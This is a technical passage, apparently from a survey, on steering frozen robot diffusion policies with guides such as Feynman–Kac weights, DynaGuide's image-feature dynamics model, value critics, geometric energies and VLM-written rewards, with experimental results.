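Sometimes the product distribution itself lies in the wrong place. With a goal between the bowls and $w=0.1$, the correct product is centred on 0.20, where no demonstrator reached, so even perfect MCMC would put the hand there. Wang and colleagues describe stochastic sampling as finding the nearest behaviour that is likely under the policy, but that holds only while the policy outweighs the objective. In the kitchen, validity still fell by 17 points. A weaker objective, early stopping or selection would help in such a case, but each reduces the pull towards the goal.

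Sometimes the objective requires more than the person intended. ITPS's point objective averages the distance to the target over the whole plan, so it pulls the start of the movement towards the target as well as the end. This is the same flaw as in the maze with the piece of gold, and fixing it takes a better objective.

What remains is error in the sampling, and here a better method can improve alignment and validity together. The clearest recent evidence comes from Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos (2026), in *BayesFP*, who used ITPS-style plain guidance as a baseline on new tasks. Their method keeps the gradient but adds Feynman–Kac weights to correct for its errors. For an objective $h = e^{-\lambda E_h}$ whose strength $\lambda$ increases during denoising, a particle's log-weight $w$ changes at the rate

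$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{d\lambda}{dt}\,E_h(x) + \nabla\log h(x)\cdot\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t(x) - f(x)\Big)$$

Here $t$ runs from noise to data, $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise the sampler adds, and $f$ is the drift of the process that adds noise during training. The bracket is the direction the base policy would move the plan if denoising were deterministic. A particle gains weight when the guide pushes in the same direction as the policy and loses weight when it pushes against it. The weights therefore favour plans that meet the objective in a way the policy already supports.

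Two of the tests used Chi and colleagues' published diffusion policies, which take no goal. In one test, two arms pass an object between them, and Sirigiri and colleagues placed a cylinder where the hand-over happens. The unguided policy hit the cylinder in 94% of runs and completed the task in 12%. Plain guidance cut collisions to 4% but completed the task in only 38% of runs, because it often pushed the arms to opposite sides of the cylinder, where they could no longer meet. Adding weights kept collisions at 4% and raised success to 56%. The weights helped with coordination between the arms, which the policy had learned but the objective did not include. In an easier pick-and-place task, success was 96% with or without guidance.

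The gains were similar on language-conditioned policies. On four household tasks that were new to the policy π0.5, success rates ranged from 0% to 14% unguided, from 2% to 27% with plain guidance and from 10% to 36% with weights. The weights did not always reduce collisions. When taking mugs off a shelf, the robot spent 1.1% of time steps in collision unguided, 7.7% with plain guidance and 9.9% with weights. The unguided robot never succeeded at this task, and it may have collided less because it rarely got far enough to hit anything.

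In a test on another language-conditioned policy, the benefit levelled off at about four particles, although Sirigiri and colleagues recommend at least eight for awkwardly shaped obstacles and real robots. The whole system ran 1.25 to 2 times slower than the unguided policy, mostly because it rebuilt its obstacle map at every decision. Sirigiri and colleagues did not test stochastic sampling, so it is unknown whether repeating noise levels would have worked as well.

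The weights can only favour plans that are already in the population. If the policy's behaviour and the objective barely overlap, the weights carry almost no information, and the method reduces to plain guidance, with the same risk of producing plans outside the training data.

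## Guides that predict the outcome of an action

A distance formula can steer a robot's hand to a place, but goals such as "the drawer is open" or "the light is on" describe the world after the movement. A diffusion policy generates only actions, so a guide for such goals has to predict the outcome of an action chunk, compare the prediction with the goal, and send a gradient back through the prediction to the actions. Du and Song's DynaGuide does this with pictures of the outcomes a user wants.

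### How DynaGuide turns pictures into a gradient

Comparing pictures pixel by pixel works poorly, because a shadow can change thousands of pixels while the drawer stays shut. DynaGuide instead compares features from DINOv2, a public image network whose weights stay frozen. DINOv2 divides a picture into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. It also produces one summary vector for the whole picture, but Du and Song found that this vector contains too little information about where things are.

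Write $\phi(o)$ for the features of a camera image $o$. A separately trained network $h$, the dynamics model, receives the features of the current image, the robot's own position readings and an action chunk $A$. It learns to predict the features of a later image:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|\phi(o_{t+H}) - h(\phi(o_t), A)\big\|^2$$

In the simulator experiments, the model predicts the last image in the recorded behaviour, although the chunk covers only 16 steps. Physics alone cannot determine an image that far ahead, so the model has to learn how people usually finished a movement that began this way. Its prediction is therefore partly a guess about the demonstrator's purpose. For the real robot, the model predicts only the image at the end of the chunk.

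The guide has to work on partly denoised chunks, so Du and Song add noise to half of the actions in its training data. Steering was much worse without this noise. The guide is trained with a squared error loss, so it learns to predict the average features of all the outcomes that a noisy chunk could lead to. Early in denoising, it may predict a blend of an open drawer and a lit lamp, much as the clean estimate blends two bowls.

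Next, the guide measures the distance $D_i$ between the predicted features and the features of each picture, and combines the distances into one number:

$$d = \log\sum_i e^{-D_i^+/\sigma} \;-\; \log\sum_j e^{-D_j^-/\sigma}$$

The first sum runs over pictures of wanted outcomes and the second over pictures of unwanted ones. Du and Song derive the formula by assuming that features follow a Gaussian centered on the prediction, so the log-probability of a picture is minus its squared distance, up to constants. They add the probabilities of the wanted pictures, because reaching any one of them is enough, and divide by the total for the unwanted ones. They use plain distance for $D$ because it was more stable in practice than squared distance.

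Adding log-probabilities would have been simpler, but it would require the outcome to match every picture at once. With squared distances, that is the same as steering towards the average of the pictures, which repeats the mistake regression makes with two bowls. Du and Song tried it, and it did not work. The logarithm of a sum behaves differently, as its gradient shows:

$$\nabla_A \log\sum_i e^{-D_i/\sigma} = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_A D_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-D_i/\sigma}}{\sum_j e^{-D_j/\sigma}}$$

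Each picture influences the actions with weight $w_i$, which is largest for the picture nearest to the predicted outcome. At $\sigma = 30$, a picture that is 60 units further away than another gets 14% of the other's weight. The smaller $\sigma$ is, the more the guide follows the nearest picture instead of averaging over many. Du and Song mostly used values between 20 and 40, with 20 pictures per goal.

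One guided denoising step then works as follows:

1. The frozen policy predicts the noise in the current chunk.
2. The dynamics model predicts the outcome of that chunk, and the guide computes $d$.
3. Automatic differentiation traces $d$ back through the dynamics model to the actions.
4. The sampler subtracts $s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\nabla_A d$ from the predicted noise and denoises the chunk.

DynaGuide runs each noise level four times, using Wang and colleagues' stochastic sampling. In a two-dimensional toy version, Du and Song plotted how the policy and the guide each influenced an agent that was about to touch a yellow square while the guide pushed towards a blue one. In the noisy early steps, the policy and the guide pushed in different directions, and their sum turned the movement towards blue. In the later steps, the policy also pushed towards blue.

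### Comparison with goal conditioning

The main experiments use CALVIN, a simulator in which a robot arm can operate a drawer, a sliding door, a switch and a button, and push three coloured cubes around a desk. Each trial ends when the robot has clearly moved something, or after 400 steps. Du and Song compare DynaGuide with a goal-conditioned diffusion policy that receives the last picture of a demonstration as an extra input, and with a sampling method that draws five chunks from the base policy and uses DynaGuide's score to pick one.

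On the drawer, door, switch and button, which stay in fixed places, DynaGuide produced the requested behaviour in 70% of trials on average, 8.7 times the unguided policy's rate of about 8%. It also beat the ITPS approach, which guides the policy towards the hand's average final position. But the goal-conditioned policy was nearly perfect, so leaving goals out of training lowered success by roughly 30 percentage points when the requested goals were exactly the kind that policy was trained on.

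Every method did worse on the cubes, which start in random places. A goal picture might show the robot touching the blue cube on the left of the desk when the cube is actually on the right. This mismatch hurt goal conditioning most. Sampling did no better than the unguided policy, probably because touching a small cube takes precision and the policy's proposals vary too much from one decision to the next.

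In another test, Du and Song created the mismatch deliberately by setting only the target part correctly, for instance with the drawer open, and randomising everything else in the picture, including the arm. This resembles practical use, since it is easier to open a drawer and photograph it than to record a robot opening it. Goal conditioning's success rate fell below 10% on average. DynaGuide's was 5.4 times higher, but still no more than about half. Sampling with the same guide also beat goal conditioning, though less consistently than DynaGuide, so much of the advantage comes from having a separate guide rather than from using its gradient.

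The goal-conditioned policy had only seen goal pictures in which the arm had just finished the task. Separation helps because neither DynaGuide's policy nor its dynamics model receives the unfamiliar pictures. DINOv2 can process almost any photograph, so the mismatch affects only the distances. If the arm is in a different place in each of the 20 pictures, its effects partly cancel, while the open drawer appears in all of them.

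The same separation explains the poorer results with familiar goals. The goal-conditioned policy learned directly which actions go with which picture. DynaGuide has to use an approximate gradient from a predicted outcome to redirect a policy that would usually do something else.

The test with poor pictures was also somewhat uneven. DynaGuide used 20 pictures at once, while the goal-conditioned policy used one per trial. The dynamics model learned from recordings on four versions of the desk, while the base policy learned from recordings on one. Du and Song also tuned the guidance scale and $\sigma$ for each experiment. A goal-conditioned policy trained on pictures with randomised arms would probably have done much better, but someone would have to foresee the problem before training, and Du and Song argue that people often won't.

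### Several goals, and outcomes to avoid

Because DynaGuide sums the contributions of its goal pictures, it can accept a goal such as "open the drawer or press the button", which a policy with one goal input cannot accept directly. When Du and Song gave it pictures of several behaviours, the robot performed one of them in 80% of trials on average. It chose among them fairly evenly and almost always performed some behaviour. Each trial ended after one behaviour, so the test does not cover performing several in sequence.

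The robot also avoided unwanted behaviours almost perfectly while still doing other things. Avoiding a behaviour is easier than producing a particular one, because an unguided policy spreads its attempts over the whole desk and seldom does any one thing. Even so, with sampling the robot performed the unwanted behaviour more often and more often did nothing. Once the hand is next to the button, all five proposed chunks may press it, which leaves no better chunk to choose.

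The formula for unwanted outcomes rewards distance without limit, so it can push movements past the acceptable outcome. Suppose the two-bowl policy, which reaches left nine times in ten, should avoid the left bowl. A guide that rewards squared distance from that bowl, with $w=0.5$, raises the right bowl's share from 10% to 99.9%, but it also centres the movements on 1.38, almost two standard deviations beyond the right bowl. With plain distance, a guide strong enough to reach the same 99.9% moves the centre only to 1.20. This may be one reason why plain distance was more stable in practice, although Du and Song's explanation is that DINOv2 features are not really Gaussian.

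A written rule can be more precise than a set of pictures. *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (2026) expresses constraints in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "never enter this region" or "reach A before B". A dynamics model predicts, one step at a time, the states that a chunk of actions would produce, and the guide follows the gradient of a score for how well those states satisfy the rule. Unlike DynaGuide's pictures, the rule can constrain how the robot reaches an outcome. Du and Song name the lack of such control as DynaGuide's main limitation.

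### Choosing a cup on a real robot

Du and Song tested DynaGuide on a real robot using a downloaded policy, which they left unchanged. The policy had been trained on about 2,000 demonstrations of putting a cup on a saucer. With a red and a grey cup at equal distances, it picks one roughly at random. With DynaGuide, it picked the requested colour and placed the cup on the saucer in 72.5% of trials on average, whereas random choice would succeed in at most 50%.

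In a harder arrangement, the red cup stood behind the grey one, and the unguided policy usually went for the closer grey cup. With guidance, the robot reached past the grey cup and grasped the red one in 80% of trials. Success did not require placing the cup on the saucer, because the policy was clumsier at placement in this arrangement. With 20 trials per policy, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, but even 58% would be a clear change for a policy that was not trained to follow requests.

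### The case for training the goal in

Du and Song's goal-conditioned policy was a basic one. A stronger version comes from Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, whose method, CFGRL, applies classifier-free guidance to robot goals. Like Reuss and colleagues, Frans and colleagues use states that the robot reached later in the same recording as goal labels. The goal-conditioned policy is then the goal-free policy multiplied by $p(g \mid O, A)$, the probability of ending up at $g$ after that action. Guidance raises this factor to the power $w$:

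$$\pi_w(A \mid O, g) \propto \pi(A \mid O)\;p(g \mid O, A)^w$$

This is the familiar product of policy and objective, with $w$ as the guidance scale. Setting $w=0$ ignores the goal, and $w=1$ gives ordinary goal conditioning, which corresponds to $w=0$ in Ho and Salimans's formula. Frans and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the resulting policy is at least as good at reaching the goal as the goal-free policy. Ordinary goal conditioning can be improved on because it imitates every trajectory that eventually reached $g$, including those that took a poor route.

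On 24 simulated tasks with $w$ fixed at 3, this method succeeded more often than ordinary goal conditioning with the same kind of network on 17 tasks and less often on 3. Average success rose only from 17% to 22% because many of the tasks were nearly impossible for both methods, but some gains were large. Success rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% when moving a cube using camera images. In a two-level version, where one policy proposes intermediate goals for another, success at steering a simulated humanoid through a medium-sized maze rose from 23% to 64%.

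Because CFGRL uses no separate guide, it also has no predictor whose errors the gradient could exploit and no outcome model that has to stay accurate on half-denoised actions. The user can still adjust the guidance strength after training. CFGRL is probably the better choice for goals that resemble the training goals, since even plain goal conditioning beat DynaGuide on the fixed parts of the desk.

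For unfamiliar goals, a larger $w$ only amplifies the network's extrapolation. It might well have worsened the results on Du and Song's pictures with the arm in the wrong place, though neither paper tested this. Frans and colleagues used goal states similar to those in the training recordings and ran all their tests in simulation.

### Value functions as guides

Another kind of guide predicts how much reward an action will bring, without describing what will happen. *QPILOTS* guides its policies with a critic of this kind, $Q(O, A)$. *Steering Diffusion Policies with Value-Guided Denoising* (Ye, 2025) learns such a critic by reinforcement learning and uses its gradient to steer a frozen diffusion policy. It reports much higher success on a standard set of manipulation tasks than earlier methods that combine reinforcement learning with diffusion.

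These guides contain a goal, and the way they learn shows why. A critic is trained to satisfy

$$Q(O, A) \approx r + \gamma\,V(O')$$

where $r$ is the reward collected while executing the chunk, $O'$ is the next observation, $V$ is the estimated value of continuing from there, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. The reward enters every training target. A critic that has learned to value a cup on a saucer therefore offers no way to extract the value of a cup in the sink, even if the robot has seen both. A dynamics model has no reward in its training, so the goal can come later. The base policy in value-guided denoising may be goal-free, but the complete system had its goal before the robot was switched on.

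Recent work on language-conditioned policies has the same structure. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a critic on a robot's attempts at a task and use the critic's gradient to steer a frozen policy. *VaLoP* (2026) lists how long its guide takes to train per task, which is the time each new goal requires. Critics transfer more easily between policies than between goals. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2025) used one value function to choose among sampled actions, which improved five language-conditioned policies.

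A critic can take the goal as an input, $Q(O, A, g)$, which lets a user change the goal without retraining. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains such critics for 25 difficult simulated tasks. The method evaluates the critic's gradient at the clean estimate and adds it to the velocity of a frozen policy. Of four ways to use the gradient, this one performed best on the harder groups of tasks, but not on the easiest. This approach moves goal conditioning from the policy to the guide, so a new goal must still resemble the goals the critic was trained on.

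In a separate comparison on 20 tasks, each with a single fixed goal, Zhou and colleagues gave their gradient guidance and CFGRL the same critic, and gradient guidance did clearly better. This version of CFGRL learns only whether each action is better or worse than average, so it loses much of the critic's information. The result is good evidence for gradient guidance when an accurate critic exists, but it does not test the goal-conditioned version of CFGRL, which needs no critic.

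Zhou and colleagues also got better results when they left out the derivative of the base network, although removing it reduced accuracy in Ye, Lin and colleagues' image experiments. Keeping the derivative's rotation but discarding its stretching worked about as well as leaving it out. The derivative apparently gives a usable direction but an unreliable strength.

### When the prediction is wrong

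How well a guide steers depends on how accurately it predicts. Zhou and colleagues tested this by retraining either the critic or the base policy on half or a quarter of the data. A weaker base policy hardly changed the results, but a weaker critic reduced success on some tasks. They explain that an inaccurate critic pushes in the wrong direction even when the policy's own action was good, so a guide can make a competent policy worse.

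In their experiments, taking the critic's gradient at noisy actions, which the critic was not trained on, produced finished actions with higher predicted value than any other method, including picking the best of many samples. Those actions were also the furthest from anything in the dataset. The robot performed poorly because the gradient had steered it toward actions whose value the critic overestimated.

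Models that predict images have similar weaknesses. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studied planners that search for actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal image. One of the models it tested, DINO-WM, predicts the same DINOv2 features as DynaGuide. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, samples new ones around them and repeats. On a task that required passing through a door in a wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. Among problems the planner had solved at some point, the predicted distance identified which later plans would fail no better than chance.

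These failures depended heavily on the task. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, 7 lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other 6 lost at most 8%. Tian and colleagues reduced the losses with a second network that infers the actions from the predicted states. They penalized plans whose actions disagreed with the inferred ones. On the door task, this raised final success from 39% to 76%. Such a penalty would be easy to add to a diffusion guide, but they tested it only with search.

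Diffusion guidance should be less vulnerable than free search, because the base policy's score pulls the actions back towards the demonstrations. That protection weakens as the guidance scale rises. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, stronger guidance improved success up to a point and then reduced it.

*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for diffusion policies. The robots started in unfamiliar poses, and some tasks also changed the lighting, background or layout, or added sensor noise. The guide pulled the predicted next state towards the most similar state in the demonstrations, to bring the robot back to familiar states. It had no new goal. The table gives success rates, and "extra data" means that the dynamics model also learned from the policy's own attempts.

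| Task | No guidance | Standard guidance | Guidance with extra data | Guidance with corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 36% | 40% | 44% | 46% |
| Tool-Hang | 27% | 22% | 31% | 36% |
| Transport | 34% | 46% | 52% | 60% |
| Kitchen-S3 | 55% | 61% | 50% | 68% |
| Kitchen-S6 | 45% | 48% | 50% | 55% |
| Kitchen-S8 | 59% | 62% | 62% | 65% |
| Living Room-S6 | 26% | 21% | 24% | 36% |
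| Average | 40% | 43% | 45% | 52% |

Standard guidance helped by only 3 points on average and did harm on two of the seven tasks. The last column corrects the predictions while the robot works. After each action, the robot compares what it sees with what the model expected, keeps a running total $e_t$ of the discrepancy, and adds a multiple of it to the next prediction:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = h(z_t, A) + \delta\,L\,e_t$$

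Here $z_t$ holds the current features, $\delta$ is the time between updates, and $L$ sets how strongly past errors count. If the model is always off in the same direction, the correction gradually removes the error. An and colleagues prove this for errors that settle to a constant, and they measured reductions in prediction error of up to 76%. The method cannot correct a new kind of error in advance, such as the first time a cup slips. It also requires the true outcome soon after the prediction, so it does not fit DynaGuide's simulator version, which predicts the end of the whole task.

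They also give more weight to features that change when the action changes, so background and lighting count for less. On three of the tasks, this weighting added 4 to 6 points to the gain from corrected predictions. DynaGuide might benefit from the same weighting when its pictures contain irrelevant details. On real-robot tasks with unfamiliar starting poses, the full method raised success from 40% to 80% for moving a peach into a box and from 20% to 70% for opening a drawer, with 20 trials each.

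### Goals that the guide already knows

A goal that the policy was never given may still be well covered by the guide's training data. In the CALVIN tests, Du and Song trained their dynamics model on recordings of the same behaviours they later requested. They used the simulator's internal state to cut continuous play into clips of one completed behaviour each. The clips had no goal labels, but the model still learned to predict the completion of a predefined set of tasks. A goal image of a half-open drawer would be a stricter test than an image of an open one.

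The cup tests used a policy described as "off-the-shelf", but they also required new data. The public recordings mostly show a single cup, so Du and Song collected 500 additional demonstrations of choosing between two cups in the experimental scene.

Other methods limit the guide to data that the policy learned from or produced. The temporal-logic guide learns from the same data as its policy, so it can handle a new rule only if the rule concerns states that the data cover. *ReGuide* (2026) trains its dynamics model on the policy's own successes and failures. The model learns how this particular robot fails, which demonstrations rarely show, but it cannot learn about outcomes that the policy never produces. In An and colleagues' table, adding the policy's own attempts to the model's training data improved the average by only 2 points.

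A separate dynamics model therefore moves the need for relevant data from the policy to the guide. It is still useful because one model can serve many goals and needs no rewards. How much work it saves depends on the size of the policy. Du and Song's simulated base policy has about 18 million parameters and their dynamics model about 16 million, and each took one to two days to train on a single graphics card. For one known goal, a goal-conditioned policy would have taken about as much training and worked better. A separate guide is worth training when the policy is too large to retrain, its training data are unavailable, or the goals keep changing.

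## Guides built from geometry, language and demonstrations

Many goals need no trained guide. "Move to that cup", "stay away from the wall" and "walk forwards at one metre per second" describe positions and speeds, so a formula can score how well a motion meets them, and the formula's gradient can steer the policy. The hard parts are locating objects such as the cup and writing a formula that captures what the person wants. Several recent methods use large pretrained models for both, and others take the objective from a demonstration or a person's corrections.

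### Attraction and repulsion

Song, Le and colleagues (2026), in *OmniGuide*, build guides from energies over positions in the room. For a target point $x^*$, the energy grows with the squared distance to it. For obstacles, the energy is minus the logarithm of the distance $D(x)$ to the nearest surface, and it applies only close to that surface, for example within 15 centimetres:

$$E_{\text{attract}}(x) = \frac{\|x-x^*\|^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad E_{\text{repel}}(x) = -\log D(x)$$

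The pull towards the target shrinks in proportion to the distance left, so the hand can settle there. The push away from an obstacle has strength $1/D$, where $D$ is the distance to the obstacle, so it is ten times stronger at 1 centimetre than at 10. To make the robot follow a path, the guide matches points of the planned movement to points on the path and adds up the squared distances between them.

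A policy outputs joint angles or small hand movements, so the guide also has to work out where these would take the robot. At each denoising step, a differentiable model of the arm converts the clean estimate of the action chunk into the paths of chosen points on the robot, such as the gripper. The guide computes the total energy $E$ of those paths, and the sampler subtracts a multiple of the capped gradient from the policy's velocity:

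$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^\tau + \delta\big(v_\theta(A^\tau, O) - \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(\nabla_{A^\tau} E,\ \alpha)\big)$$

Unlike DynaGuide's dynamics model, the arm model comes from the robot's geometry and needs no training on recorded outcomes. However, the guide can score only where the robot's body goes.

Attraction and repulsion can also cancel. If an obstacle is between the hand and the target, the two gradients may be equal and opposite at some point, and a robot that followed only the energy would stop there. Song and colleagues built such a scene and report that the base policy's learned tendency to keep moving pushes the robot away from that point.

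### Steering a humanoid with cost functions

In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of hand-written cost functions on a goal-free policy, using the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They first used reinforcement learning to train controllers that reproduce recorded human walking, then ran those controllers in simulation and trained one diffusion model on the results. The model receives the last few states and actions and generates the next 16 steps, with no goal or instruction as input.

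Like Diffuser, it generates future states along with the actions, so a cost function can score them directly. For steering by joystick, the cost is the squared difference between the planned velocity and the commanded one. For walking to a point $g$ and stopping there, it combines position $p_t$ and velocity $v_t$:

$$G = \sum_t \big(1-e^{-2d_t}\big)\,\|p_t-g\|^2 + e^{-2d_t}\,\|v_t\|^2, \qquad d_t = \|p_t-g\|$$

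With distances in metres, when the robot is one metre from the goal, the position term has a weight of 0.86 and the speed term 0.14. At 10 centimetres, the weights are 0.18 and 0.82, so the robot brakes. The gradient treats these weights as constants, because otherwise guidance could reduce the speed penalty on a fast-moving plan by steering it away from the goal.

The obstacle cost uses the same logarithm as OmniGuide's, summed over the parts of the robot's body. Below a small distance, the cost becomes quadratic, so it stays finite even if a plan passes through a wall.

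Whether this steering worked depended on how the model represented the body. Liao and colleagues compared a version that predicts the positions of all body parts with one that predicts joint angles. In 50 runs each, the robot had to walk forwards, walk backwards and turn both ways on command. The body-position version succeeded in 80% of runs and the joint-angle version in none. Small errors in joint angles add up along a limb, so the predicted position of the foot can be far off. The joint-angle version was also less stable when the robot was pushed while walking, staying upright in 72% of runs compared with 100% for the other. Liao and colleagues suspect that guidance moved the already fragile joint-angle controller further out of distribution.

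On the real robot, the same model walked to waypoints, followed a joystick and avoided obstacles, with a motion-capture system supplying positions. These were demonstrations without success rates. Because the training data contained varied walking, most of the required behaviour was probably grade one. When the requested skill was too different from the current one, the model often stayed in its current mode despite the guidance.

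The policy mostly kept the robot still in unfamiliar situations, such as when it had fallen or a frame blocked its way, whereas controllers trained by reinforcement learning often make robots thrash about. An operator could therefore pick the robot up and put it back in a familiar pose.

### Adding geometry to a language-conditioned policy

Song and colleagues use their energy functions to guide two language-conditioned policies, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 in simulated kitchens and π0.5 on a real arm. Both policies already have an instruction, and the guide helps them carry it out.

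The target point can come from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. The VLM marks candidate points in the camera image, then checks each one against the instruction. A depth estimate turns the chosen pixel into a point in space. Using a VLM helps when the instruction requires general knowledge, such as which of two bins takes a drinks can. A hand-tracking model can extract a path from a single video of a person doing the task by following the person's thumb.

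In the headline results, guidance raised the success rate from 28.7% to 82.4% and the share of collision-free runs from 7.0% to 81.0%. On the real arm, guidance beat both the unguided policy and a specialised alternative on all nine tasks, though each task had only ten trials. One alternative optimised the policy's finished movement to avoid collisions, but it often failed when the original movement was very unsafe. This is evidence for steering the movement during generation rather than repairing it afterwards.

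Part of the benefit came from choosing the starting noise. Before denoising, the method draws several starting noises, roughly predicts where each leads, and keeps the one with the lowest energy. In an ablation, this step alone raised success by 8 percentage points and cut collisions by 18. Gradient guidance alone raised success by 20 points and cut collisions by 34, and using both raised success by 26 and cut collisions by 46.

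A repulsive energy protects only the points it is applied to. Song and colleagues varied these points in a task of turning a kitchen tap's spout:

| Points on the robot that the energy covers | Task success | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 8% |
| Gripper | 84% | 14% |
| Gripper and one other point | 72% | 48% |
| Five points | 66% | 62% |

When the guidance covered only the gripper, the rest of the arm still hit the furniture in most runs. Covering five points prevented most collisions but lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points compared with no guidance, because the extra pushes interfered with the task. Collisions do not count as failures in this task.

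### A vision-language model that writes the reward

OmniGuide's energies have a fixed form, and the VLM only fills in the target. *VLS* (short for Vision-Language Steering) has the VLM write the objective itself, as computer code. Given a camera image with depth and an instruction, the method builds its guide in four steps:

1. The VLM names the objects that matter for the task, and a segmentation model outlines each one in the image.
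2. The depth readings turn the outlined pixels into points in space. The method groups these by position and by their DINOv2 features, the same image features that DynaGuide uses. Each group becomes a keypoint, such as the position of a mug's handle.
3. The VLM divides the task into stages, for instance reaching for the mug, lifting it and placing it on a plate.
4. For each stage $s$, the VLM writes a function $R_s(A, P)$ that scores an action chunk $A$ using the keypoints $P$.

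For the reaching stage, the function could return the negative of the distance between the hand's planned positions and the mug's keypoint. The code can use only differentiable operations, such as distances, dot products and soft limits, which rules out pass-or-fail tests. The gradient passes through this function, so the VLM does not have to be differentiable and does not run at every denoising step.

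The sampler adds $\nabla_A R_s$ to the denoising steps in the usual way. It scores the noisy chunk directly, the crudest of the approximations described earlier, whereas OmniGuide scores a clean estimate. To compensate, it repeats each noise level four times on diffusion policies, as in Wang and colleagues' stochastic sampling. It also generates a batch of chunks, pushes them apart early on to keep them varied, and uses Feynman–Kac resampling to favour the high-scoring ones.

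### Results on the simulated desk

*VLS* includes a test on CALVIN, the simulated desk from the DynaGuide experiments. The base diffusion policy in that test is almost certainly goal-free. Without steering, it produced the requested behaviour about 9% of the time on the drawer, door, switch and button, close to the 8% for Du and Song's goal-free policy.

With steering, success rose to 87% on these fixed parts and to 94% on the three coloured cubes, which start in random positions. The comparison includes new runs of DynaGuide and ITPS on the same base policy. The paper reports a lead over both of 15 to 25 percentage points in one passage and up to 31 in another.

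A keypoint gives a cube's current position, whereas DynaGuide's goal pictures often showed the cube somewhere else. The improvement over DynaGuide therefore comes at least partly from better information about the scene, which the method needs a depth camera to get. ITPS did reasonably well on the fixed parts but failed on the cubes, where no preset target position can be right for every run. All these behaviours appeared in the robot's training, so the results concern selection among known behaviours (grade one).

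In an ablation that removed parts of the method one at a time, success fell almost to zero without the gradient, even though the method still generated ten chunks and resampled them by score. Removing either resampling or the force that keeps chunks apart reduced success much less, though the robot took longer. In Singhal and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, selection alone beat gradient guidance. Part of the difference may be that this method scores chunks while they are still noisy, whereas Singhal and colleagues scored estimates of the clean image.

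### Results with language-conditioned policies

LIBERO-PRO is a set of simulated household tasks designed to differ from those in a policy's training data. The most relevant changes here are a new task in a familiar-looking scene and a familiar instruction with the objects moved. The base policy was a version of the language-conditioned π0.5 trained on the original tasks. The first number in each cell is its success rate without steering, and the second is its success rate with VLS.

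| Group of tasks | New task | Moved objects |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 12.0% → 33.5% | 29.0% → 38.0% |
| Spatial | 48.5% → 54.0% | 41.0% → 42.0% |
| Long | 21.5% → 25.5% | 11.0% → 15.5% |
| Object | 10.5% → 41.0% | 16.0% → 45.0% |
| Average | 23.1% → 38.5% | 24.3% → 35.1% |

Overall, success rose from 23.7% to 36.8%. More than half of the gain came from the Object group, in which the robot puts a named grocery item into a basket. In these tasks the guide mostly has to direct the hand to the correct item, which a keypoint does well. The gains were small on long tasks and on tasks that depend on how objects are arranged.

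On a real arm, also with π0.5, the method raised average success on familiar tasks from 50% to 69%. In the hardest test, which required putting a previously unseen mug on a green plate, the unsteered policy scored 0% and the steered one 40%. With 20 trials and half credit for grasping the correct object, 40% could mean anything from eight complete successes to sixteen grasps with no placements. Either would improve on the unsteered policy, which never grasped the mug.

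### Taking the objective from a demonstration

A keypoint reward usually describes where a movement should end and leaves the rest to the policy. *VG-Steer* (Bucker, Anantharam et al., 2026) instead uses a successful run to describe the whole movement. Before the robot starts, the system searches a collection of earlier runs for the one whose image and instruction are most similar to the current ones. It then splits that run into phases wherever the hand slowed down.

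For each phase, a VLM chooses which relations to track. For picking up a can of soup, these include the distance from each finger to the can, the angle of the gripper and how far it is open. The system then records how each relation changed during the run. A second step matches objects between the two scenes, so that a cylinder can replace a cube, for example.

At each denoising step, the guide predicts how the current chunk would change the same relations and compares the prediction with the recording:

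$$\mathcal{L}(A) = \frac12\sum_n\sum_t w_n\big(d_{n,t}(A) - d^*_{n,t}\big)^2$$

Here $d_{n,t}(A)$ is the predicted value of relation $n$ at step $t$, $d^*_{n,t}$ is the recorded value, and $w_n$ is the relation's weight. Because most relations are distances between things, the recording remains useful when the can has moved. The guide also tracks the robot's progress and can go back if a grasp fails.

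The size of the correction mattered as much as its direction. The system rescales the gradient to length one, tries a range of step sizes, and uses the one that reduces $\mathcal{L}$ most. If none reduces it, the system makes no correction. On the two LIBERO-PRO changes above, π0.5 succeeded 26.3% of the time without steering. Adding the raw gradient with a fixed step lowered this to 23.8%. Searching for the step size raised it to 35.0%, and also rescaling the gradient raised it to 37.5%.

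Bucker and colleagues also tested how steering affects changes that π0.5 already handles well, and reran VLS for comparison:

| Steering | New task | Moved objects | Altered objects | Reworded instruction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 26.3% | 83.0% | 92.3% | 56.9% |
| VLS, gradient only | 17.3% | 21.5% | 18.3% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| VLS, full method | 32.0% | 27.6% | 45.8% | 61.5% | 41.7% |
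| VG-Steer, object labels from the simulator | 40.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% | 75.0% | 53.9% |
| VG-Steer, object labels from a VLM | 24.8% | 24.5% | 47.5% | 55.3% | 38.0% |

The gradient-only row complicates the ablation in *VLS*, where the gradient was the only essential part of the method on the simulated desk. Here, the gradient alone made the robot perform worse than no steering. The two tests use different base policies and tasks, and besides omitting resampling, the gradient-only version used a single chunk and fewer denoising steps. The full method also scored lower in this rerun than in the original paper, averaging 29.8% rather than 36.8% on the first two columns. Bucker and colleagues attribute the gap to a different copy of the base policy, changes in the VLMs and chance.

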